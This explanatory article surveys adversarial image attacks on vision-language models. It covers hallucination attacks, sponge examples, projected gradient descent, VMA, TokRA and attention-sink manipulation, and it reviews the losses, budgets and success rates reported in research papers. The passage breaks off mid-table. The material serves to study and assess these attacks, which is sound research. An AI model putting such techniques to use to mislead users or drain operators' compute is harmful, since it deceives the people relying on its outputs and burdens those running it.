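# Hallucination attacks and sponge examples against vision-language models

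## What are hallucination attacks and sponge examples?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, for example to caption photographs, read documents or answer questions about a picture. Hallucination attacks and sponge examples both abuse these models with a crafted input, usually an image changed too slightly for a person to notice. A hallucination attack increases hallucination, which is text in the answer that the image contradicts or doesn't support. A sponge example increases the energy, time or memory the model uses to process the request. The term "sponge example" comes from 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues.

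A hallucination attack slightly alters an image's pixels so that a vision-language model describes things that aren't there, while a sponge example alters them so that the model writes a very long response. For example, a photograph might show a dog chasing a frisbee past a bench in a park, with no people in sight. Under a hallucination attack, the model might write a fluent description that adds two people watching from beside a parked car. With a sponge example, the description starts with the dog and then continues through the grass, the weather and a fountain until it reaches the operator's length limit. Any false object or long text is enough for these attacks, whereas in targeted steering the attacker chooses the exact sentence in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, altered images so that four models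 answered a request for a description with the name of an academic conference.

Models also hallucinate without an attacker. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model captions an ordinary image of two men reaching for a frisbee in a park and adds a parked car that isn't there. A hallucination attack therefore amplifies an existing fault, and its effect can only be judged against the hallucination rate on unaltered images.

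### How a vision-language model writes an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each small patch. A connector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer.

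LLaVA, an open model that many of the attack papers use, is one of the simplest models with this design. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), its encoder is CLIP, an existing network that learned to match pictures with captions, and its connector is a single matrix that maps each image vector into the space of word vectors. Newer models keep the overall design but refine its parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token". The report adds that the model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 still inserts visual tokens into the stream of text tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains. Once inserted, image vectors sit in the language model's context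 like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the patch vectors of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far. A decoding rule picks either the most probable token or a random one from the likely ones, and the model adds it to the text and repeats the step. The loop ends when the rule picks the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of an answer, or when the text reaches a length limit.

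Both attacks exploit this loop. Every token depends on the earlier ones, so a nonexistent car mentioned in the second sentence becomes part of the context for the third. The model also predicts when to stop, and the probability of stopping depends on the image, so an attacker who can lower that probability can keep the model writing.

### Perturbations and how attackers find them

A perturbation is the small change that an attacker adds to an image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied perturbations against image classifiers, and attacks on vision-language models use the same framework. The attacker may change any number of pixels, but no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8 a value of 120 may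 end anywhere between 112 and 128. Many papers write this budget as 8/255.

A larger budget makes the attack stronger but the alteration more visible. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) crafted sponge examples that lengthen the model's answer. They tested BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, on photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday scenes. BLIP-2's answers were about 9 tokens long for the original photographs, 92 for versions altered at ε = 2, and 227 for versions altered at ε = 8. Between those two budgets, a standard score of perceptual difference from the original rose almost tenfold.

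To find the perturbation, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent. The attacker first expresses the goal as a number, the loss L, which falls as the output approaches what the attacker wants. For a sponge example, L can be the average probability of the end-of-sequence token. The gradient of L then shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. The attacker nudges every value in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

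xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. Π projects the image back to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues write a plus where this formula has a minus, because their attacker wants to raise a classifier's error. The attacker uses gradients, as in training, but adjusts the image instead of the network's weights. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with α = 1 and ε = 8. A pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in sixteen such steps, so most of the run revises the pattern as a whole.

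Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much better perturbations. But their networks sorted small pictures into ten classes, whereas the loss of a vision-language model depends on a sequence of generated tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues found plain projected gradient descent too weak to make LLaVA produce exact sentences. The other two attacks have looser goals, which are easier to reach with this method. Random noise doesn't help a sponge attacker. When Gao and colleagues added it to photographs, the answers of BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, still averaged 10 tokens.

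Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them, such as anyone who downloads an open model, has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial service, can send inputs and read outputs but cannot compute gradients. Black-box attackers usually build the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the closed one, hoping that both respond alike. *Mirage in the Eyes* assumes an attacker with full access to a surrogate and no access to the target.

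### Why attackers prefer pixels to words

An attacker could alter the question instead of the image, but gradient methods are harder to apply to text. A pixel value can move from 120 to 121 and change the loss slightly, whereas changing a word means swapping in a different token, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help. An image also has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust at once, and people notice an odd word far sooner than a slightly different shade of green.

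Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the difference by replacing words in the prompt with synonyms, separately adding random noise to the image, and comparing how far each change shifted the model's token probabilities. The noise shifted them more. They also derived a smaller guaranteed-safe radius for images than for text, under an assumption about how strongly the text encoder reacts to its input. Neither result quite settles the matter, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a synonym swap with the size of pixel noise. The practical argument, that pixels allow small changes and words do not, seems stronger.

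### Who bears the harm

A hallucination attack makes the model's output wrong, which can harm a user who trusts a caption or another program that acts on it. *Mirage in the Eyes* lists medical reasoning, autonomous driving and robotics among the exposed uses, along with any assistant or customer service tool that accepts uploaded pictures. The attacker wants the answer to stay fluent, because garbled text would alert the reader or trip a filter.

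A sponge example harms the operator, who pays for the hardware and electricity, and other users if they have to wait for the same machines. Gao and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. The attack works even if nobody reads or believes the answer, so the attacker can upload the image and discard the output, whereas a hallucination attack needs an image that will reach another person or another person's model.

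### How researchers measure the effects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the oldest of the common hallucination scores, CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Its main version, CHAIRᵢ, is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image. The attacked caption of the park mentions a dog, a frisbee, a bench, people and a car. The people and the car are absent, so the caption scores 2/5, or 40%. A companion score, CHAIRₛ, is the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. Some later papers count whole captions instead of sentences, which makes a long caption more likely to be counted as containing a hallucination.

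Software computes CHAIR by matching the words in a caption against 80 object classes from MS-COCO, using a list of synonyms that maps words like "player" to "person". It treats an object as present in the image if either the dataset's object labels or its human-written captions include it. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, but it misses invented objects outside the 80 classes, such as a fountain, and wrong details about real objects, such as a brown dog described as white.

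CHAIR scores can also change without an attack. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of MS-COCO images. The second set of captions was about 40% longer, and CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. This is a serious weakness when CHAIR is used to measure attacks, because an attack may also change how much a model writes.

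Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier test. It uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from those frequent in the dataset, or, for the "adversarial" set, from those that often appear alongside the objects in the image. The main score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms. F1 needs to be read together with the share of all answers that are "yes". MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the adversarial set and still had an F1 of 66.67, with an accuracy of 50%.

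POPE's answer key comes from MS-COCO and contains mistakes. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images, which changed the ranking of models. Mistakes in the key can account for most of a strong system's apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up models that inspect images in several steps, reports that the original key marked 234 answers wrong in one part of its evaluation. Under the new labels, 137 of these were correct and another 41 were removed because the questions were ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors. POPE also tests only whether a model recognises an object when asked about it, so it cannot show what the model would mention unprompted in a long description.

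Recent papers often use another language model to score long descriptions. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, GPT-4 receives detailed human annotations of each image and checks the answer sentence by sentence for false objects, attributes and relationships. The score is the percentage of sentences that contain a hallucination, and a related score counts words instead. This method is much stricter than CHAIR. On unaltered images, GPT-4 found hallucinations in between 53% and 63% of the sentences that four open models wrote. The score is also noisy. Random noise at a budget of 2/255 raised it by 5.2 percentage points for one of these models, MiniGPT-4, close to the 6.5 points that the best attack achieved on the same model, so differences of a few points are somewhat suspect.

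Sponge examples are easier to score because their effects are physical or countable quantities. Output length is the number of tokens in the answer, latency is the time in seconds that the model takes to respond, and energy is the electricity in joules that the processor uses meanwhile. Gao and colleagues estimated energy with NVIDIA's monitoring software on a single graphics processor. They found that latency and energy both rise roughly linearly with length, which is why so many sponge attacks on these models try to make answers longer. On BLIP, their altered MS-COCO photographs raised the average answer from 10 to 319 tokens, the latency from 0.21 to 5.13 seconds and the energy from 9.5 to 407 joules. Since 407 joules would run a ten-watt lamp for only about 40 seconds, the extra energy use becomes serious only over many requests. The results also depend on the maximum answer length, which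 Gao and colleagues set at 512 tokens.

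## How do these goals differ from steering a model to a chosen answer?

Hallucination attacks and sponge examples have looser goals than targeted steering, so they can succeed in many more ways, but their goals are harder to express as a loss that gradient descent can lower.

### The three objectives

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, q the question and y the model's answer. In all three attacks, x′ must stay within the perturbation budget ε. A steering attacker fixes a target string t, made of the tokens t₁ to tₖ, and looks for the x′ that makes this string most probable:

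maximise P(t | x′, q) = P(t₁ | x′, q) · P(t₂ | x′, q, t₁) · … · P(tₖ | x′, q, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

The other two attackers want a high average score over the answers that the model might write:

hallucination attack: maximise E[ H(y, x) ]

sponge example: maximise E[ C(x′, y) ]

H measures how much of the answer the original image contradicts or fails to support, for example the share of mentioned objects that are absent from it. C is the number of tokens, seconds or joules the request uses, and E is the average over possible answers to x′ and q.

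Steering fits the same pattern if t scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, because the average score is then P(t | x′, q). In that sense all three attackers face the same problem, but only the steering attacker has a formula that is easy to compute. The attacker feeds the model the target's earlier tokens in place of the model's own choices (teacher forcing) and reads the probability of each next token. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can compute the gradient.

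For H and C, the exact average is over every answer the model could give. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible answers of 20 tokens. An attacker could sample and score a few answers instead, but because tokens are discrete, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen text unchanged. The score then stays the same, and the attacker can't use its gradient to work out how to change the image.

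Attackers therefore lower a proxy loss, a smooth quantity inside the model that tends to change with the real goal. For hallucination, the proxy may be the distance between the encoder's vectors for the original and altered images, or the model's attention to certain tokens, as in the attention-sink attack of *Mirage in the Eyes*. For sponge examples, it is often the average probability of the end-of-sequence token. A proxy can improve without bringing the attacker closer to the real goal. For example, the average probability of stopping may fall a long way, but the answer still ends if that probability is high at a single step.

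### Measuring success and avoiding notice

A program can check a steering attack by comparing the model's output with the chosen answer, and a sponge example by counting tokens. Neither check requires knowing what the image shows. Checking a hallucination attack does, but building one may not, because an attacker can push the encoder's vectors away from their starting point without knowing what is in the image.

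For a sponge example, researchers must also decide how much cost counts as success.

The attacks also differ in how easy they are to notice. A fixed sentence looks odd when it doesn't answer the user's question. An attack that replaces the content of the image can be harder to spot. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) point out that a coherent alternative description gives a human auditor little sign of tampering. A hallucination attack that only pushes the answer away from the truth may produce an incoherent answer. A sponge attack can succeed with gibberish, but the operator's records of answer length and response time will reveal the attack.

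Who a steering attack harms depends on the string the attacker chooses. A false caption harms the person who reads it, while prohibited text may harm the company whose model generated it.

### Can one attack serve every goal?

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang and colleagues treat all of these goals as cases of output manipulation. They reason that an attacker can translate any task into a desired output and then force the model to produce it. They call their method the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA). The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and a revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

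Wang and colleagues developed VMA because projected gradient descent failed completely on LLaVA. They attribute the failure to the objective and the projection step. Small errors in each update add up over the chain of token probabilities, so the search gets stuck, and projection adds abrupt jumps whenever it pulls a pixel value back within the perturbation budget.

VMA removes the projection by writing each pixel value as

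x′ = a + σ(z) · (b − a)

where a and b are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows and σ is a smooth function that turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The attacker adjusts z freely, and x′ cannot leave the permitted range. For the updates, VMA uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. The first average smooths the direction of each step and the second adapts its size.

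Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Phi3, a small open model from Microsoft. With neither change, the attack succeeded 71% of the time and needed 104 iterations on average. The new pixel formula alone raised success to 79%, the running averages alone to 88%, and both together to 96%, in 26 iterations. But even 71% is far from the complete failure on LLaVA, and in another test on Phi3, success rose from 10% to 90% when they increased the step size from 0.001 to 0.1, so poor tuning may explain part of projected gradient descent's poor results.

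Wang and colleagues combined five prompts, ten images and ten target outputs into 500 cases for their main steering test. They report an average success rate of 90.25% over four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL), although the figures in their table average 90.75%. The table also gives Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL identical figures on four of the five prompts, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In the preprint, they used GPT-4o to judge success. In the conference version, they describe string matching as suitable for this test and add a larger evaluation with 1,000 random cases, but they print the same table for the smaller set, so it is not entirely clear how strict the standard for success was behind the 90% figure.

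*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) described an attack of this kind before VMA, whose developers believed theirs was the first. It altered images so that a model repeated the user's text between words the attacker had chosen. Starting from five random photographs, with four random dictionary words for each, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues also credit Bailey, Ong and colleagues with making LLaVA print a fixed string in 94% of attempts at ε = 4/255.

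The VMA paper is more original in its range of goals. The table below gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models, first on unaltered images and then at ε = 4/255.

| Goal | What counted as success | Unaltered images | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The model tries to answer a prohibited request | 0.58–42.77% | 80.84–99.81% |
| Hijacking | The answer fits a different task from the one requested | 24.12–81.37% | 66.87–97.60% |
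| Hallucination | The model denies an object that is present | 0.34–6.69% | 98.97–100% |
| Privacy breach | The answer contains private information | 0% | 70.78–99.09% |
| Refusal | The model declines a harmless request | 0–0.62% | 88.20–96.89% |
| Watermarking | The answer is irrelevant to the prompt | 0% | 78.29–90.35% |
| Sponge example | The answer reaches 10,000 tokens | not given | over 70% |

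These rates are high, but most of the tests are less strict than the loss that the attack minimizes. In the jailbreaking test, VMA fixes only the opening of the answer and the model writes the rest. In the hijacking test, Phi3 counted as hijacked in 81.37% of cases in one set without any perturbation, because a classification and a caption of the same picture can look alike. The privacy test has a more serious problem, because GPT-4o checked whether the answer contained private information but not whether that information was true. An attacker who has to write the whole answer in advance can't learn anything new from the model, though an attack that fixes only the first few words could in principle reveal information the attacker doesn't already know.

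### Does the unified account hold?

The hallucination test does steer the model to a chosen answer, but the target is only a word or so long. Wang and colleagues took 518 images from the POPE benchmark, chose one object present in each, and altered the image so that the model would deny that the object was there. The attacker picks this answer in advance, and it happens to be false. At ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded at least 98.97% of the time. The reported percentages correspond to 583 images rather than 518, but this makes little difference to the result.

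The result is weak evidence about hallucination in longer text. If the image made a model answer "No" to every question, the model would score 100%, even if it then described the same picture accurately. CHAIR wouldn't count these denials, because it doesn't measure missing objects. Making a model mention a nonexistent parked car in a fluent paragraph of description is a different task, and it has no single target string.

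Wang and colleagues also give examples in which one altered image leads LLaVA to wrong answers under two wordings of a question. For instance, LLaVA gives Vint Cerf as the answer both when asked who invented the World Wide Web and when asked who its "father" is. These errors are about the world, not the content of the image. In another example, LLaVA names Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 US election, but it might have given that answer without an attack because it dates from 2023.

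The sponge test doesn't fit the account because it has no desired output to maximise. Wang and colleagues delay the end-of-sequence token until the model has written at least 10,000 tokens, and those tokens can be anything. To express this goal in VMA's formula, the attacker would have to write a 10,000-token text and force the model to reproduce it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation becomes harder as the target gets longer.

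Making a model produce a specific long answer is much harder than making it produce any long answer. Suppose an altered image gives each token of the target a 99% chance of following the ones before it, and the model samples its tokens at random. A target of ten tokens then appears in full about 90% of the time, one of 100 tokens about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens practically never. A sponge attacker only has to keep the model from producing the end-of-sequence token. If that token has a one in 100,000 chance at each step, the answer passes 10,000 tokens about 90% of the time, whatever the other tokens are.

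At ε = 4/255, more than 70% of the attempts reached the limit. The average response took over 200 times longer on DeepSeek-VL and 400 times longer on the other three models. These ratios are large partly because the ordinary answers were short. If time grew in proportion to length, a 400-fold increase to 10,000 tokens would imply ordinary answers of about 25 tokens. Gao and colleagues, who stopped BLIP at 512 tokens, measured a 24-fold increase in latency. Comparing the two results gives almost no indication of which attack is stronger.

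VMA uses the same optimiser for all these goals. Its pixel formula and update rule can lower a steering loss or an end-of-sequence loss, but the attacker must still choose the loss, and for sponge examples and free-form hallucination, choosing it takes most of the effort.

### Replacing one object with another

Some attacks are both hallucination attacks and a form of steering. For example, an attacker may want a model to describe a tank as an ambulance, in whatever words it uses. The answer is a hallucination because the picture contains no ambulance, and the attack is a form of steering because the attacker chose the ambulance in advance. Many sentences would satisfy this attacker, but far fewer than would satisfy someone who wanted any false description.

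Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) compared these two goals directly in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the source of the tank example. They computed gradients only through the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. They altered each image so that its encoder vectors moved towards those of a target photograph when they wanted a chosen description, or away from those of the original image when any false description would do. They used 1,000 source images, each with a random target, and a separate language model compared the resulting one-sentence descriptions.

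At ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255, attacks aimed at a chosen description succeeded in 2% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Untargeted attacks, which had no chosen description, succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every model. Zini and colleagues conclude that disrupting a description is easier than directing it. Both tests used the same models, images and budget, but the untargeted test was less demanding. An untargeted attack passed if the new description differed in meaning from the old one, even if it was vague or garbled, so the 93% doesn't measure how often the attacks produced convincing false descriptions.

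The lowest of the targeted results, 2%, came from Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues call highly robust. Yet VMA made the closely related Phi3 produce fixed strings in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the prompt. VMA ran its gradients through the whole model and optimised the exact output it later tested, whereas Zini and colleagues stopped at the encoder and took only 50 steps. That a model resists one kind of loss is weak evidence that it will resist another. A goal that more answers would satisfy is easier to reach only if the attacker has a loss that leads to one of those answers.

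Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test of substitution. The model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there, with each question asked in a new conversation. Their attack, TokRA, compares the altered image with a target picture g at every position in the grid of visual tokens:

L = − average of cos( fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(g) )

Here fᵢ is the visual token at position i, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The average covers every position and all four sets of visual tokens that Qwen3-VL passes to its language model. The attack moves each token towards the target and away from its old value, so it inserts one object and removes the other at the same time.

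On 469 pairs of MS-COCO images, TokRA passed the full test in 8.7% of cases at ε = 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed-string attack, from the same family as VMA, that optimised the image to produce a one-word label in answer to a question about the main object. Its pass rate stayed near 24% from 4/255 upwards. Making a model name the target in answer to one question evidently doesn't make it treat the image as a picture of that target. The attack did well on the question it was built for, but it often failed to make the model deny the original object, and it failed to make the target the focus of a free description.

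An attack can make a model deny an object that is in the image without making it name the attacker's target. Zhang and colleagues adapted a third method, PA-Attack, which changes the image's representation as a whole instead of position by position. When they raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the model denied the original object in 31% of cases, up from 7.5%, but it named the target in only about 0.5%. A hallucination benchmark that tests only for objects that are present would show the attack getting stronger, while one that counts invented objects might show almost no change.

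TokRA's failures are often still hallucinations. At ε = 4/255, the model confirmed the target object in 80.6% of cases, more than twice the strict success rate. In 42.4% of cases, it confirmed the target but the attack failed on one of the other questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a related effect, semantic fusion, in which the model merges both pictures into one plausible scene. In one example, it describes the tabby cat from the target picture lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original dog photograph. Many of these images fall short of a complete substitution but would satisfy an attacker who only wants a false description. The 80.6% may slightly overstate the hallucination rate, because Zhang and colleagues paired images by main subject and some originals may have contained the target object in the background.

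On 128 pairs of short videos, TokRA passed the strict test in 35.9% of cases at ε = 1/255, where no colour value changes by more than one level. The clips came from a different dataset, so the gap between images and video may have other causes. All of these results assume white-box access and an input that reaches the model without compression or rescaling. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones.

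### Forced refusals

A forced refusal denies service to the user but usually takes less compute than a proper answer, because an apology tends to be shorter. Wang and colleagues took 161 pairs of images and questions that most of the models normally answer, and altered the images so that the models would decline. At ε = 4/255, this worked in at least 88.20% of cases on every model. The method is a form of steering because the attacker supplies the opening words of an apology, though the judge accepts any wording that amounts to a refusal.

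Wang and colleagues overstate the effect of this attack when they describe the service as unavailable. The model declines the request that contains the altered image but still answers everyone else, whereas a sponge example can slow down other users' requests on the same machine. Like a hallucination attack, a forced refusal matters only when the image reaches a model that someone other than the attacker relies on, such as an automated moderator that then declines to check the image.

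An image's owner may also want to stop models from describing it. In a watermarking test, Wang and colleagues altered 874 Van Gogh paintings so that models asked to describe them would output random tokens. With perturbations limited to ε = 4/255, this protected at least 78.29% of the paintings on each model. At 16/255, it protected at least 93.14%.

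## How can an image make a model describe things that are not there?

An altered image can cause hallucination by changing the visual information that reaches the language model or how much the language model uses it. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) takes the second approach. Wang and colleagues alter an image so that the model's attention concentrates on one word or punctuation mark in its own answer, and they expect the text after that point to match the image less closely. The attack raised hallucination in four open models by a few percentage points, though it is less clear that attention was the cause.

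### Attention sinks

A language model uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens. When it processes token j, it gives each available token i a weight a(j, i) and mixes in that token's information in proportion to the weight. For every j the weights add up to 1, so when one token receives more attention, less is left for the others, including the tokens that carry the image.

An attention sink is a token that receives very high attention weights from most of the tokens after it, although it usually carries little meaning. In a grid whose rows are the attending tokens and whose columns are the tokens they attend to, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. Researchers first described sinks in text-only models, where the sink is usually the first token. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) attributes this to the rule that the weights each token assigns must add up to 1. A token with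 nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always available.

OPERA, a 2024 method for reducing hallucination, extended the idea to sinks in the middle of an answer. According to *KVSmooth* (2026), OPERA identified text tokens that carry little information but keep drawing the most attention, and heavy attention to these tokens correlated strongly with hallucination. Wang and colleagues tried to explain this correlation and then exploit it.

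### The two-part pattern in training captions

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. They examined two public datasets, LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the first from captions and object positions, and GPT-4V, which accepts images, wrote those in the second. Many of the answers first describe the image and then add loosely related remarks. One describes children working on laptops in a classroom and ends by commenting on the modern, technology-filled learning environment. Another explains that three zebras live in a zoo and then discusses the educational role of zoos.

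To measure this pattern, Wang and colleagues calculated each sentence's CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. A sentence that matches the image scores high. In both datasets, the scores dropped after the first few sentences. Captions that models wrote for photographs from Visual Genome, a densely annotated collection, showed a similar drop under all three decoding rules tested. In these captions, the average CLIPScore was markedly lower after the sink than before it.

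They also found that up to 73.5% of the sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5's answers were punctuation marks, articles and other tokens without content. Inside the model, the vectors for sink tokens resembled the vectors for the image and question more closely than the vectors for other generated tokens did.

The rest of the diagnosis is conjecture, and Wang and colleagues mostly present it that way. They suggest that the model uses a sink token to separate the two parts of its answer and to store a summary of the image and question. The model then relies on this summary instead of the image when it writes the second part. A single token can't hold everything in the image and question, and they suspect that the loose remarks in the training data also teach the model to store partial or wrong information there.

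The measurements also fit simpler explanations. If CLIPScore falls steadily through an answer, the average after any dividing point will be lower than the average before it, with or without a sink. A comparison with randomly chosen dividing points would show whether the decline changes at the sink. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) describes such a gradual change, in which a model relies more on its own earlier words and on language patterns as the answer gets longer. A low CLIPScore is also an unreliable sign of hallucination, because a remark about the atmosphere of a classroom can be true without matching anything visible.

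Wang and colleagues did not train a model on captions without the closing remarks, which would have tested the link to the training data directly. Instruction tuning probably didn't create sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that image tokens that act as sinks stand out in the same vector dimensions as the sinks of the underlying language model, which suggests that vision-language models inherit the behaviour from text training. Instruction tuning could still affect where sinks appear in an answer.

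Shukla and Kira offer separate evidence for the link between sinks and hallucination. In their analysis, 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink. But they treat punctuation marks and conjunctions as sinks, and these are common in any text. If every seventh token were a sink, five of the six tokens between sinks would be within that range, so about 83% of errors would fall there by chance.

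### How the attack changes the image

The attacker needs white-box access and begins by letting the model describe the current image. Let hᵢ be the vector that the model holds for token i at a chosen layer (its hidden state), and let h̄ be the mean of these vectors over all input tokens, from both the image and the question. For every token in the answer, the attacker calculates

sᵢ = cos(hᵢ, h̄)

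and selects the token k with the highest value. Natural sinks resemble the input, so Wang and colleagues take this token to be the one most likely to become a sink.

The attention loss then strengthens it:

L_attn = CE(A′, k)

A′ contains the attention weights of token k and every token after it. CE is cross-entropy, a standard training loss that falls as a model gives more probability to the correct label. Here the label is k and the attention weights take the place of probabilities, which gives

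L_attn = −(1/m) · Σ log a(j, k), summed over the m tokens j from k to the end of the answer

The loss falls from 2.3 to 0.69 when all of these tokens increase their attention to k from 10% to 50%. Lowering the loss therefore produces the vertical stripe of an attention sink.

The embedding loss makes the chosen token resemble the input more closely:

L_emb = max(0, σ − cos(hₖ, h̄))

σ is a threshold that Wang and colleagues set for each model after observing its natural sinks. Below the threshold, the loss pushes hₖ towards the input mean, and once the similarity reaches σ, the loss is zero and the push stops. They chose this cut-off so that the token would hold only incomplete and misleading information. The formula can't guarantee that, because the similarity between two vectors doesn't show whether the information in them is accurate.

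The attacker minimises the sum

L_attn + α · L_emb

while keeping every pixel within the perturbation budget ε. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two losses and was 1 in the experiments. After each step of projected gradient descent, the model describes the new image and the attacker selects k again. The attacker can't know in advance how long the answers will be or which decoding rule the target will use, so the perturbation has to encourage sinks in general instead of at one fixed position. In practice, the sentence structure changes little between steps, and the selection tends to stay on a few tokens for several steps at a time.

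Both losses are proxies, since neither measures which objects the model mentions or whether its description is true. Optimizing them will increase hallucination only if sinks cause it or if the perturbation has some other harmful effect.

Wang and colleagues ran only 30 steps with a step size of 5, whereas Gao and colleagues used 1,000 smaller steps for verbose images. If the 5 is on the same 0 to 255 scale as the budget, a single step can push a pixel to its limit when ε is 2 or 5. Such a short, coarse search may have missed better perturbations, so these losses may work better than the reported results show.

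### Results on four open models

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, all from 2023. Each model described images from the annotated set HalluBench, and GPT-4 judged every sentence of the descriptions. The models used beam search, a decoding rule that keeps several candidate answers (three here) and returns the most probable.

The table gives the share of hallucinated sentences on unaltered images and the change, in percentage points, at each budget. Each pair lists the change under the attack first, then under random noise of the same size.

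| Model | Unaltered images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91% | +2.01 / −2.57 | +5.50 / +0.36 | +3.88 / −2.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62% | +0.64 / −2.25 | +2.74 / −0.50 | +5.45 / −2.23 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13% | +3.29 / +5.22 | +2.89 / +2.98 | +6.46 / +0.57 |
| Shikra | 52.95% | +3.09 / +3.12 | +4.93 / −1.07 | +3.36 / −1.20 |

At the best budget for each model, the attack added between 4.93 and 6.46 percentage points to a rate that was already above 50%. The models wrote three to five sentences per image, so that is roughly one extra false sentence for every four or five images. A larger budget didn't always help, since the attack worked better at 5/255 than at 8/255 on InstructBLIP and Shikra.

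The number of sentences per answer hardly changed, so the attack, unlike verbose images, does not work by making answers longer. LLaVA-1.5's average answer shrank from 116 words to between 97 and 108. As a result, the share of its sentences that were hallucinated rose, but the number of hallucinated words per image fell at every budget, from 79 to between 63 and 75. The most striking figure Wang and colleagues give for these tests is that up to 75.74% of the words in an answer from LLaVA-1.5 were hallucinated, but the figure was already 71.68% on unaltered images.

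The attack often increased hallucination more under other decoding rules. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, Shikra's share of hallucinated sentences rose from 45.70% to 56.02%, the largest white-box increase in the paper. Under nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the most likely tokens, the largest increases ranged from 6.92 to 8.74 points.

Two human experts checked some of the answers written under greedy decoding. At 8/255, they found that hallucination rates rose by 2.78 points for MiniGPT-4 and 5.14 points for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 2.96 and 7.87 in GPT-4's evaluation. Their percentages were also a few points lower overall, probably because GPT-4 counts a true statement as a hallucination if the annotations don't mention the object. The effect evidently doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement, though GPT-4 may overstate it for LLaVA-1.5.

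The answers also remained fluent under attack, according to GPT-4's ratings of their grammar, word choice and sentence structure. In one example, InstructBLIP originally described a dog leaping for a frisbee at a swimming pool. After the attack, it described the same leap in a stadium, in front of a large audience.

Wang and colleagues also tested short answers with OK-VQA, a set of questions about MS-COCO images that require outside knowledge. An answer receives full marks if at least three of five human annotators gave it. The largest white-box losses were:

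| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Largest loss in points | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
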